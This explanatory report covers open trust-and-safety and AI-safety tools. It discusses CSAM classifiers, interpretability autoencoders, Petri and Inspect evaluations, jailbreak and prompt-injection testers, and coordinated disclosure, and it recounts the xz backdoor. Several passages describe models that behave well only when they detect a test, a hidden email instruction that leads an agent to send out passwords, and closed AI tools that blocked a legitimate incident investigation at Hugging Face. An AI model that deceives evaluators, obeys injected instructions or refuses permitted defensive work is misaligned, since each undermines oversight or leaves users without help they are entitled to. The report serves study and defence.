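On 9 November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry, where governments, UN agencies and funders look for open technology. The registry has more than 250 entries, including Wikipedia, and Coop is the first for trust and safety. The alliance assesses a project's licence, ownership, documentation and privacy, among other things. Its approval is a reason to trust that Coop is open and responsibly designed, but the assessment does not measure how much abuse the software catches.

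### What platforms report

Bluesky is the best-documented user of Osprey. Blaede and Bertucio report that Osprey processes more than 45 million Bluesky events a day, and that the first set of automated rules produced over 100,000 enforcement actions a day, or roughly one for every 450 events. These figures show that Osprey can handle a large platform, but they don't measure how many of the actions were mistakes. Comparing Osprey with Bluesky's earlier tools would also be difficult because the platform was changing so quickly. Chang, in *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, notes that Bluesky grew from about 15 million users in November 2024 to about 39 million in September 2025.

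Discord runs far more events through Osprey than Bluesky does, according to Blaede and Bertucio, who give no exact number. They also list Matrix, an open messaging network of independently run servers, as a user. Discord's *How ROOST is advancing online safety* reports that more than 360 million people are on platforms with open safety tools. Discord is a founder of ROOST, and the figure measures how many people the tools reach, not how many they protect.

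ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence for smaller platforms. Kyodo is a messaging service whose users have sent over 700 million messages in two years. Its old system could group reports only by user, and the backlog kept growing. Staff also had to file every NCMEC report by hand. Kyodo now runs Coop for six reviewers at $260 a month, which ROOST says is 60% less than the alternatives. The team reviewed about 5,600 cases in one week and sent NCMEC 19 reports in less than two weeks.

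The price is impressive, but it covers only the servers and related services. Kyodo also has to pay its reviewers, and its engineers had to install the software while the documentation was incomplete. Volunteers and ROOST staff helped them, and Kyodo's chief executive says one problem was fixed within two days. Khan had warned that small developers might lack the skills to adapt open tools. Kyodo's experience shows that a small team can manage with a lot of help, though it's less clear that many such teams could get as much.

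ROOST also claims that the 19 threats to children would otherwise have gone undetected, but it doesn't explain the basis for this claim. Kyodo was already reporting cases before it had Coop, so some of the 19 might have been found anyway, though later and with more work.

The most striking saving comes from an organisation with tens of millions of users, which ROOST does not name. In June, ROOST wrote that the organisation estimated a reduction of about 95% in its annual costs for safety tools. By November, the same figure was applied to "the safety team's costs". The June version is more believable, because a team's costs would normally include wages and cutting them by 95% would be far harder.

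All of these figures come from ROOST, its founders or the platforms that use its software. None comes from a controlled comparison, either of similar platforms with and without the tools or of two systems processing the same content. The case that Coop is cheap and usable is fairly good, but the claim that it makes users safer still rests mostly on inference.

### What stays closed

Although Coop and Osprey are open, some of the parts that detect child abuse are not.

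| Component | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Coop, Osprey and Meta's hash-matching software | Anyone, with the source code |
| PolicyLM and gpt-oss-safeguard | Anyone, with the weights |
| Lists of fingerprints of known abuse images | Organisations that apply to NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity |
| OpenAI's CSAM classifier | Organisations that OpenAI approves, free of charge and through its servers |
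| The abuse images used to train and test classifiers | A few authorised organisations |

Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, and every new viewing harms the victims again, so no open project can publish them as training data. The lists of fingerprints used to detect these images contain no pictures, but there are still reasons to restrict them. For example, offenders could use a public list to find out which of their images the authorities already know about.

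OpenAI released its classifier on 16 November 2026. To get access, an organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST says this is because the material is sensitive. The base-rate example suggests another good reason, since a platform without reviewers could not sort the few correct flags from the many false ones. According to ROOST, Coop is the only free tool that provides both review and reporting. This open tool can therefore help a small platform qualify for OpenAI's closed classifier.

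The platform still depends on OpenAI's permission. If OpenAI withdrew the service or began to charge for it, the platform would be in much the same position as Smyte's customers, although it would keep its review system. Kyodo also depends on OpenAI, because its copy of Coop sends content to another OpenAI service for checking.

Access to the closed parts is becoming more important as regulators demand more. In November 2026 the British regulator Ofcom extended its hash-matching requirements to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. ROOST argues that if rules get stricter without better tools, only established companies could be able to comply. It also complains that the process for getting access to hash matching has been opaque, which seems fair, since the application process can be clear even if the lists stay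 secret.

### Do open tools help people evade them?

Blaede and Bertucio say openness is taboo in trust and safety because people fear that "bad actors will figure out how to get around our protections". The fear is reasonable, since a spammer who learns that a platform blocks accounts after twenty messages a minute can avoid the block by sending nineteen.

A platform can use an open rules engine and keep its rules private. Anyone can read Osprey's code to learn how it processes a limit on messages, but Bluesky doesn't publish its limits and can change them at any time. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure even if everything except the key is public, with the limits in place of the key. Platformer also cites the record of open security software, where readable code has mostly helped defenders. That argument may hold for bugs in Coop or Osprey, but it is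 less convincing for abuse, because spammers adapt to each new rule.

Opening a tool's engine while keeping its rules secret gives less protection when the tool is a classifier. Someone who downloads an open-weight classifier can reword a threat in private until its score falls, and the platform never sees the failed attempts. Keeping the policy and the threshold secret makes this testing less reliable, but probably not useless. If the classifier runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can notice repeated attempts and block them. This is a good argument for keeping some detection models closed even when the software around them is open.

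Platforms can make evasion harder by combining several kinds of evidence. Someone who rewords a threat still needs an account, and Osprey's rules can use that account's age, address and past behaviour. It is hard to say how much evasion open tools cause in practice, because the figures from Bluesky and Kyodo count events, actions and reports, not the abuse that got through.

### How accurate is detection?

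Until November 2026, platforms had little public information about how well CSAM classifiers worked. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* attributes this partly to a lack of competition. Developers of general AI models publish their test results because customers have hundreds of models to choose from, while child safety has only a few suppliers. Testing is also legally difficult, and the first company to publish its failures invites criticism that competitors that don't publish theirs avoid.

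OpenAI published a model card with its classifier, the first for any CSAM classifier, according to ROOST. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlight the card's most worrying result. The classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble those on real platforms, the classifier is much more likely to miss abuse of Black children than of other children.

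Nobody can tell whether rival classifiers are better or worse, because their developers have not published comparable figures. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for revealing the gap and expect it to investigate the cause. Two of the five, Camille François and Juliet Shen, work at ROOST, which helps distribute the classifier, so they have some interest in its success, but the number they publicise reflects badly on it. The card also shows weaker performance on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video.

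OpenAI's other results are more encouraging. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) relays an estimate, based on images that users had uploaded, that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as much abuse. Reviewers would therefore have about half as many images to check, and each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct.

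Three companies tested the classifier before its release. At fal, which runs image-generating models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At the video service invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children. These percentages aren't comparable, because the first two describe what happened after a flag, while the third is the share of harmful material that the classifier found.

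Fal's result of 72% is far better than the one in a hundred in the base-rate example. To reach 72% in that example, a classifier that found nine of the ten harmful images could raise only three or four false alarms per million images, instead of a thousand. Some of the difference must come from counting only high-confidence flags. But abusive images may also be more common among those fal checks than on an ordinary social network, and a platform with less abuse should expect a lower percentage from the same classifier.

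On 10 November 2026, ROOST announced a study, led by the researcher Rebecca Portnoff, of how accurately existing tools detect CSAM. The study is meant to identify gaps in the tools' performance and produce a practical guide for testing them. ROOST calls the research independent, although Google and OpenAI fund ROOST and supply detection tools that work with Coop. A useful comparison would run every tool on the same abuse images, supervised by an organisation legally allowed to hold them. It would also need a large sample of ordinary uploads, because a collection of mostly abuse images can't show how many false alarms a platform's reviewers will face.

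## What do open communities contribute to AI safety?

Platforms use tools to detect abuse in what people post. Making AI models safer also requires finding out how they work, testing them, and protecting the systems around them. Participants in the Columbia meeting of November 2024 mapped the open tools that developers could use for this work after training a model. François and colleagues sort these tools by the kind of harm they address and by the stage of work: gathering data, adjusting the model, filtering, testing and monitoring.

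The map's coverage is very uneven. For harmful content in general, it lists eight testing tools but only one for monitoring, a watermarking program not intended for live products. It lists no open test specifically for child safety. The group also found few tests for media other than text or for languages other than English, weak protection for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using other software), and few ways for people affected by a system to influence it.

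### What weights show that an interface does not

Most people use a closed model through an interface that takes in text and returns text, sometimes with the probability of each word. A researcher who has a model's weights can run the model privately and record its activations, the numbers each layer computes to predict the next word. The researcher can also change an activation partway through and see whether the answer changes, which helps distinguish a pattern that causes a behaviour from one that merely accompanies it.

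Safety researchers want this access because a model can behave well in a test for more than one reason. A model that refuses to help with a fraud might always refuse, or it might refuse only when the request looks like a test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard safety methods, which deal only with a model's behaviour, are not robust against the second kind of model.

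Activations are hard to read, however. A single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units and stores them as overlapping combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to pull these combinations apart. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives its first step as:

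c = ReLU(Mx + b)

Here x is the list of activations, M and b contain numbers the autoencoder learns, and c is a longer list giving the strength of each "feature". ReLU turns negative results into zero. A second step approximately reconstructs x from c. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features, in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

Suppose a layer has two activations, with the values 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has learned three features. Feature A points in the direction (1, 0), B in the direction (0, 1), and C in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If b is zero, their strengths are 3, 4 and 5. Some autoencoders use a variant of ReLU that sets strengths below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 4.5, only C remains nonzero, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) equals (3, 4), so one feature accounts for both activations. If C is strong when the model processes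 scam emails and absent otherwise, a researcher might label it "fraud".

Training such autoencoders for a large model is expensive, so it helps if somebody does it once and shares the result. Google did this in 2024 with Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders for two of its small open models, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind’s Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* extended this to every layer of every Gemma 3 model, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, which few universities could manage.

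The new set also includes transcoders, which approximate the computation inside a layer and let researchers trace how one feature leads to another. Google DeepMind suggests using them to study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and to check whether a model's written reasoning matches what happens inside it, which researchers can't tell from the text alone. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides similar autoencoders for several of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, so researchers can now look for the same effects in models from different companies.

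The labels on features are guesses about what the features mean, and outsiders can check them. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether the labels for Gemma Scope 2 still fit when the language, script or wording of a text changes. The autoencoders it examines have 16,384 features per layer, with only about 10 to 20 active at once. The study repeats its main analysis on two smaller Gemma models and on a Llama model with a different set of autoencoders. It gives a safety tool the kind of independent scrutiny that advocates of openness hope for.

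It is less clear whether such research has made models safer. Barez and colleagues note that retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features, and they warn of false confidence. A company that monitors a "fraud" feature may miss frauds that the model represents in some other way. They also doubt that current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. Open weights have clearly let people outside the big laboratories do this research, but so far it has done more to improve the tools for studying models than to produce proven protections.

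### Tests that other people can run

Safety tests do not usually need a model's weights, but they can benefit from open-source test software. If every organisation writes its own, two of them can report different results for the same model because they set up the test differently. Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024, gives them a common structure. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure by which the model attempts them, and a rule for scoring the answers. Another tester can then run the same test on a different model.

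The institute is a government body that tests advanced models, but outsiders can use and extend its software, Inspect. Researchers contribute tests to a public collection called Inspect Evals, and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have adopted Inspect. A small group with an idea for a test can write just the tasks and scoring and use Inspect for the rest.

Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates more of the work. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an AI assistant at an energy company discovering that its employer has been overcharging pensioners. One model, the auditor, plays the customers and managers and invents the documents the assistant finds. The model under test responds as it would to real people. After many turns, a third model reads the conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic first tested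 14 models with 111 of these descriptions.

Petri lets a researcher try an idea in minutes, but its scores are only as reliable as the model that assigns them, and the model being tested may behave differently if the invented documents look fake. People still have to read the worrying conversations. Petri needs only an ordinary interface, so it also works on closed models, and closed laboratories can benefit from open test software.

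Security teams have their own open tools. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes Garak, which checks a model for data leaks, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in material the model will read). Microsoft's PyRIT automates attacks on a model so that developers can find its weaknesses before attackers do. Microsoft's newer tool, Assert, turns requirements written in ordinary language into tests that a computer can run.

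Published safety tests can still be poor. François and colleagues cite research showing that many tools in an OECD catalogue for trustworthy AI used faulty or discredited measures. They also complain that most open safety tests consist of fixed, single questions, while real misuse may unfold over a long conversation. Once fixed questions are public, a developer can also train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes its score a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Petri's improvised conversations partly address both problems.

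### Filters around a model

Developers can also use safety classifiers to block harmful requests before they reach a model and harmful answers before they reach the user. Checking the answers matters because a request that looks innocent can still produce something dangerous. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, which are both on the Columbia map, can check requests and answers. Mistral's Shieldstral is a more recent open classifier.

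Open-weight models seem to need such filters more than closed ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a robot that looks after patients. The median violation rate was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 proprietary ones. The comparison is not entirely fair to the open models, because companies often build filters into the services that run their closed models. Age also matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a violation rate of 93.3%, comparable to the worst open-weight models.

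A filter can change this ranking, but perhaps not for everyone. Suppose a classifier stops 90% of violations in English and only 60% in another language. If the test's median rates applied in both languages, the results would be:

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, no filter | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Open-weight model with the filter | 7.3% | 29.1% |
| Proprietary model as tested | 23.7% | 23.7% |

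The filtered open-weight model is much safer than the proprietary one in English and somewhat less safe in the other language. The 90% and 60% figures are invented, but the direction of the difference is plausible. François and colleagues found that existing filters, and the data available for training them, concentrated on English text in chatbots. A developer who tests a filter only in English could easily believe the problem is solved.

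Open classifiers are at least easier to compare. Many give a score, so a tester can measure how many harmful items they catch and how many false alarms they raise at any threshold. If a service returns only "allowed" or "blocked", a tester can measure its performance only at the threshold the provider chose. François and colleagues could not compute average precision, the usual summary of these results, for closed systems such as Microsoft's Azure service and GPT-4, because the interfaces did not return the necessary scores. A closed service could offer the same advantage by returning its scores, without publishing its weights.

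### Open tools for cyber defence

In July 2026, NVIDIA and other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to share open models and tools for defending software and AI agents. Their main example was a recent break-in at Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of the well-known open models. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with closed AI tools, but these blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Its staff instead ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on the company's own machines and used it to examine more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, which helped them contain the break-in.

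The case is a good argument for letting defenders have a capable model that nobody else can switch off. Using such a model also kept sensitive evidence on the victim's own computers. But this is only one case, and NVIDIA had a reason to publicise it. A closed provider could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing its filters for them. Advance approval would be more useful to large companies that expect attacks than to a small company that discovers an intruder outside working hours.

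The alliance grew quickly, from about 35 founding members to more than 120 by early August. Members include Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Mistral, Mozilla and the volunteer-founded research group EleutherAI. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the laboratories best known for advanced closed models, were absent. All three joined Akrites, a Linux Foundation project for repairing vulnerabilities in important open-source programs, so their absence may have more to do with the alliance's campaign for open weights than with any objection to helping open-source software.

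Many of the alliance's tools address a gap that the Columbia group identified, the lack of protection for agents. For example, an agent summarising a person's email might read a message with a hidden instruction to send the person's passwords to a stranger. A classifier might miss the instruction, and the model might follow it. NVIDIA's OpenShell limits which files an agent can see and what it can do. If the passwords are outside those limits, the agent cannot send them, even if the model follows the instruction.

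Other tools help people find out what an agent has done. Uber has opened key parts of a system that reconstructs the chain from a user's request through the agent's reasoning to each action. NVIDIA reports that the system covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices. These figures are good evidence that it works at scale, but they don't show how many attacks it has stopped. Cisco has released two small models that locate known vulnerabilities in a codebase.

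The alliance is not responsible for everything on its members' list. PyRIT, for example, was already on the Columbia map more than a year before the alliance existed. The alliance mostly adds coordination. Its main joint product so far is a draft scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would confidentially report security incidents involving AI and learn from each other's. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have to meet deadlines, such as notifying customers within 72 hours. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the draft as a starting point for discussion and says the scheme should cover open and proprietary systems equally.

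### Who gains from the alliance?

NVIDIA has a clear commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips that run AI models, and every organisation that runs an open model on its own machines is a possible customer. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, says that capable open models extend competition "beyond model developers to chips, applications, and services". According to DevStyleR, NVIDIA also leads a separate coalition that is developing an open model on NVIDIA's cloud service.

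In its launch statement, the alliance also asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets and warns that blanket restrictions on the most advanced ones would weaken defenders. Many members would lose business under such restrictions. This does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to treat the alliance's claims about the safety of open weights with more caution than its code, which anyone can examine without trusting the companies behind it.

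On 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) welcomed the move in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, having found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the group. Neutral management should make it harder for NVIDIA to favour its own products. It does less about interests the members share, because a foundation can be neutral between companies that all want open models to remain legal.

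### People who never chose the system

The alliance does little to address another gap on the Columbia map, which is that affected communities lack a say. Its tools serve the organisations that run AI systems, but the people those systems affect are often not users. François and colleagues mention faulty machine translation in asylum cases. An applicant whose story is mistranslated did not choose the software, may never see the translation, and has no account through which to report the error.

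Participants in the meeting therefore wanted research on when such people could influence a system's design, from the list of harms that developers test for to the rules that a filter applies. They observed that the existing lists probably over-represent the views of those who build AI. Open tools let others act on a different view. A refugee organisation, for example, could write and publish its own test of asylum translations. But somebody would have to pay for the work, and publishing the test would not give the organisation any power to make the agency that bought the translation software consider the results.

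### Could closed laboratories provide the same access?

A laboratory could offer many of these benefits without publishing its weights. It could return probabilities and activations through an interface, or run outside researchers' experiments on its own servers. Those researchers could then study the strongest models, whereas researchers who rely on open weights usually work on weaker ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites estimates that open-weight models are six to twelve months behind. Deceptive behavior that appears only in the most capable models might be impossible to find in an open-weight model such as Gemma. Controlled access would also avoid giving criminals the same model.

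*The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that open models support important research that closed ones do not allow, especially work that examines or alters a model's parameters. It also explains why some researchers prefer closed models, which are often the most capable, have convenient interfaces and do not have to be installed on special hardware. A student with a laptop may find a paid interface more accessible than an open model that needs several data-centre chips.

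*Position* (2025) suggests, as a compromise, requiring the leading laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their closed models. Google comes close to this voluntarily by publishing Gemma and the tools for studying it while keeping its most capable models closed. As evidence that small models are useful, *Position* counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used Llama or models derived from it to work on attacks, defences or interpretability. Several of the resulting methods later worked on closed models too. The count shows that safety researchers use open weights, but estimating how much of the field depends on them would require the total number of safety studies.

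In a much larger count, *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) finds that 53.6% of studies from the era of large language models, covering language model research in general, used at least one open-weight model. The share in safety research could be higher, because interpretability research needs access to weights, or lower, because many safety tests target the leading closed systems. The figure also doesn't show how many studies needed an open model, since researchers may have chosen one because it was free.

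The same study has stronger evidence about the problems with closed access. Of 20,575 papers that used closed models from major providers, 71.6% relied on at least one that its provider had retired or marked for retirement by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, the providers had shut down every closed model used, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official interface, for example to check a report that a defence worked. Anyone who has kept a copy of an open model's weights can still run it, although Tse and colleagues note that reproducing its training would also require the data and code.

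Laboratories could solve this problem by keeping old models available to researchers. Independence is harder for them to offer, because a company that grants access also decides who gets it, which experiments they may run, and whether to renew the arrangement after an embarrassing result. A contract or a law could limit that discretion, and an outside body could choose the researchers. Without such protections, the researchers most likely to find serious faults in a closed model would need permission from the company that their findings could harm most.

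## How does a well-run open project handle safety problems?

Anyone may examine an open project, but announcing a dangerous flaw publicly right away would alert attackers before users had a fix. Most large projects therefore use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and the project publishes it once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed.

### From private report to public notice

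Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made picture can give an attacker control of any server running a certain open-source photo library. The library is imaginary, but its rules resemble those of curl, a real open-source tool for transferring data that has many billions of installations. The schedule might look like this:

| Day | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends a private report | The researcher |
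| 1 | Somebody replies that a person has read it | The project's security team |
| 4 | The team confirms the flaw and rates it "High" | The security team |
| 5–27 | The team writes and tests a fix, drafts a notice and obtains a CVE number | The security team, with the researcher |
| 28 | The team warns distributors | The security team, within the distributors' rules |
| 33 | The fix enters the public code | The maintainers |
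| 35 | The new version and the notice come out | The maintainers |
| 42 | The team publishes the original report | The security team |

A researcher who finds a flaw first has to decide whether to report it privately, which is easier if the project publishes a contact. curl takes reports through HackerOne, a website where only a few trusted people can see them. It refuses reports by email because its team loses track of them. If a project has no contact, the researcher may give up or describe the flaw in the public bug tracker, where attackers can read it.

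It is also risky for a project to go silent after receiving a report, because a frustrated researcher may publish the problem. Some large projects rely on very few people to prevent this. At GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, one person had tracked all security reports since 2020. In July, GNOME (2026) announced that this person would stop taking on new reports in November, and the role had no successor yet.

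The security team then judges whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. curl has four severity levels, and asks reporters to move anything rated Low or Medium to the public tracker, where anyone can help to fix it. It also lists problems that it doesn't count as vulnerabilities, such as small memory leaks. A team that mistakes a serious flaw for a minor one could expose it, but without some sorting the team would have too many reports to handle. Most reports to the private security team of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, turn out to be ordinary bugs, according to the project's instructions for reporters, *Security bugs*.

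Because the photo library's flaw is rated High, the team repairs it in a private branch, a copy of the code that only the team and the researcher can see. This means fewer people check the repair. The kernel's developers warn that a small closed group is less likely to find the best fix, because it may overlook legitimate uses of the code or be unable to test it widely.

Most Linux users get the library from a distributor such as Debian or Red Hat, which has to prepare its own updated package. The team therefore writes to a private mailing list for distributors a week before the release. Under the rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, members may use the information only to protect their own users and must report any leak immediately. To join, a distributor needs a record of releasing security fixes within ten days of publication. Sharing the secret with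 a slower distributor would do little for its users.

Openwall (2026) records 139 reports to the list from January to October 2026, with a median of 6.73 days before publication. In May, a reporter asked for five days of secrecy about Dirty Frag, a flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine on any major Linux distribution, but it became public about four hours later. A report that ended up on the public list under the heading "AI slop" had the longest delay, at almost 58 days, far over the list's limit.

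Once a fix is in the public code, an attacker can study it to find the flaw. curl therefore allows at most 48 hours between publishing the fix and releasing the new version. Users who are slow to update remain exposed for longer, a delay known as the patch gap.

The notice describes the flaw, the affected versions and any workaround. It also includes the CVE number, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. The curl project can assign these numbers itself. The kernel's security team leaves this to a separate group because it thinks assigning numbers can delay the repair. Users are more likely to overlook a flaw that never gets a number.

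curl publishes all the reports it has received, including the invalid ones, so outsiders can check whether the team dismissed something it shouldn't have. The Linux kernel's security team keeps its correspondence confidential forever, which may reassure people who report problems but makes the team's judgement much harder to examine.

### Why keep anything secret?

An embargo, the agreed period of secrecy, lets users get the fix on the same day that attackers learn of the flaw. It also leaves users unprotected for longer if somebody else has already found it. Projects balance these risks differently:

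| Who sets the limit | Longest secrecy | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel security team | 7 days, exceptionally 14 | When a finished fix is ready for release |
| Openwall's list for distributors | 14 days, preferably under 7 | When the reporter writes to the list |
| GNOME | 30 days | When somebody reports the flaw |

Until August 2026, GNOME gave its maintainers up to 90 days to fix a security flaw before publishing it. They either fixed a flaw within about three weeks or never fixed it, so the remaining two months protected nobody. Publishing the neglected flaws could even help, because outsiders sometimes tried to fix them once they had a CVE number.

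Open projects also find it hard to keep secrets. Kernel developers normally email a proposed change to a public list before anyone adds it to the code, but secret security fixes skip this step. *The Sound of Silence* (Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues, 2020) showed that the missing email reveals the fix. The researchers collected 516,197 messages from about 200 mailing lists over seven months of 2019 and compared the changes proposed there with 30,396 changes in the kernel's code. Their program scored the similarity of each proposed change to each change in the code, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same text). If no email scored above a threshold for a change in the code, that change had probably arrived through a private channel.

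The program found public emails for about 96% of the changes. Of the other 1,240, 112 cancelled earlier changes or came from Linus Torvalds, who maintains the official code. The researchers went through the rest by hand and found 29 changes that fixed 12 vulnerabilities, which the programmers responsible confirmed. An attacker using this method would have to read about six changes a day, which might take ten minutes. For most of the 12 vulnerabilities, the attacker would have had between 2 and 179 days before Debian or Ubuntu included the fix.

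Embargoes can still be useful despite this result. Ubuntu already had the fixes for three of the vulnerabilities before they became public, so secrecy worked as intended in those cases. The worst arrangement is to discuss a fix in private and then publish it without warning distributors, because a determined attacker can then find the flaw before the people who need to act know about it. Ramsauer and colleagues recommend preparing distributors in advance for severe flaws and handling the others openly. They could not tell how many secret fixes their method had missed.

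An embargo also depends on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime, which AI has made less likely. The Linux kernel now requires reporters to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers often find the same one on the same day, though reporters should still withhold the code that triggers it. In the kernel's *Documentation* discussion, one participant objected that not everyone yet knows about a bug that anyone could find. GNOME rejected immediate publication as unkind to maintainers who might feel they had to rush, and chose its 30-day limit as a compromise.

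### Preventing flaws and sabotage

Preventing flaws is better than having to disclose them. In October 2026, curl's maintainer listed nearly thirty preventive practices in the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026).

Many of curl's safeguards are meant to catch honest mistakes. People and AI tools review the code, and automated tests run on every change. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks, runs continuously. curl also bans certain error-prone functions and checks that no piece of code becomes too complicated to follow.

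Other practices make sabotage harder. Everyone who can change curl's code must use two-factor login, so a stolen password is not enough to change it. The project rejects binary blobs, which are files that people can't read, and confusable Unicode characters, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like a Latin one. Nobody may rewrite the code's recorded history. curl's releases are signed and reproducible. A signature shows that a file came from somebody with the project's secret key and that nobody has altered it since. Because the releases are reproducible, anyone can rebuild one from the public code and compare the result with the official file to check that the publisher added nothing.

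Practices help only if people follow them. Linux kernel developers must discuss ordinary changes publicly, but Ramsauer and colleagues found that one maintainer had added about 40 changes without public discussion in seven months. Most maintainers they asked had forgotten to email the changes out for discussion.

Downstream users need a dependency list, an inventory of the components in their software. A company with a good list could find out within minutes whether it uses the photo library. The components that other components bring with them are the hardest to include. Teams review these only about half the time, according to a survey of 308 security practitioners described in OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). The most common reason for postponing a fix was fear of breaking something (28%). That fear is a good argument for another item on Stenberg's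 list, keeping curl's interfaces stable so that users can always update.

It is difficult to measure whether such practices reduce vulnerabilities, because a careful project also looks harder for flaws and publishes what it finds. A project that starts fuzzing will probably report more vulnerabilities the next year, even though its code is getting safer. The survey avoids this problem by focusing on how quickly teams fix alerts. Among those with a dedicated team or role for AI-related security threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others. This is only a correlation, and teams with such a role probably have more staff in general. The article's author also runs ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors. A better test would compare projects before and after they adopt a practice, with the same effort spent looking for flaws in both periods.

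### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. For years its creator, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending patches that seemed legitimate. A few months later, according to techyes' *Xz utils linux backdoor attempt*, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens started emailing Collin to complain about bugs and slow progress. Nobody has found a trace of either outside the xz community, and investigators believe that both were fake identities created to push Collin into accepting help. Tan became a co-maintainer and, as The Intercept (2024) reports, could then add code without anyone's approval.

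In July 2023 Tan changed how OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects, tested xz, switching off a feature that the backdoor would later use. Early in 2024, Tan added two files that were supposedly sample archives for tests but contained the hidden code. Unreadable files did not look out of place, because compression tools need to be tested on damaged archives. The script that activated the code was only in the packaged releases, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, not in the public repository where reviewers would normally look.

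The real target was SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Several distributors had modified their SSH server in a way that made it load xz's library. The backdoor then replaced a function the server uses to check login keys, which let anyone with the attacker's key run commands on the machine.

Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), posted on 29 March, he describes first suspecting Debian's package and then tracing the problem to xz itself. Most of the affected distributions were very new or continuously updated, according to Linux Compatible, so the backdoor had not yet reached most servers.

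Several of the practices on curl's list would have done nothing to stop this attack:

| Practice | Probable effect on the xz attack |
|---|---|
| Two-factor login | None, because Tan was using a legitimate account |
| Signed releases | None, because the attacker had the signing key |
| Human review | Little, because Tan could approve Tan's own changes |
| Fuzzing | Little, because Tan had changed the test settings |
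| No binary blobs | Could have kept out the hidden code, though xz needs some binary test files |
| Reproducible releases | Could have exposed the script that was missing from the public code |

When another reader of Freund's message asked whether earlier releases were safe, Liguori (2024) pointed out the problem with the key and advised against trusting even the older files on the project's website. Requiring a second person to approve each change would have been more useful, but xz had almost no one to do this, since people other than Collin and Tan had made only 110 of the project's 2,657 contributions.

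Openness helped after Freund became suspicious. Freund was not part of the project, but could trace a slow login into the project's source code. With a closed program, an outsider would have had to persuade the vendor to investigate. The public emails also let the programmer Russ Cox reconstruct, in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, how Tan had gained Collin's trust. When GitHub, the site that hosted the code, disabled the repository and broke the links in Freund's message, Patrakov (2024) reposted the links using a surviving copy.

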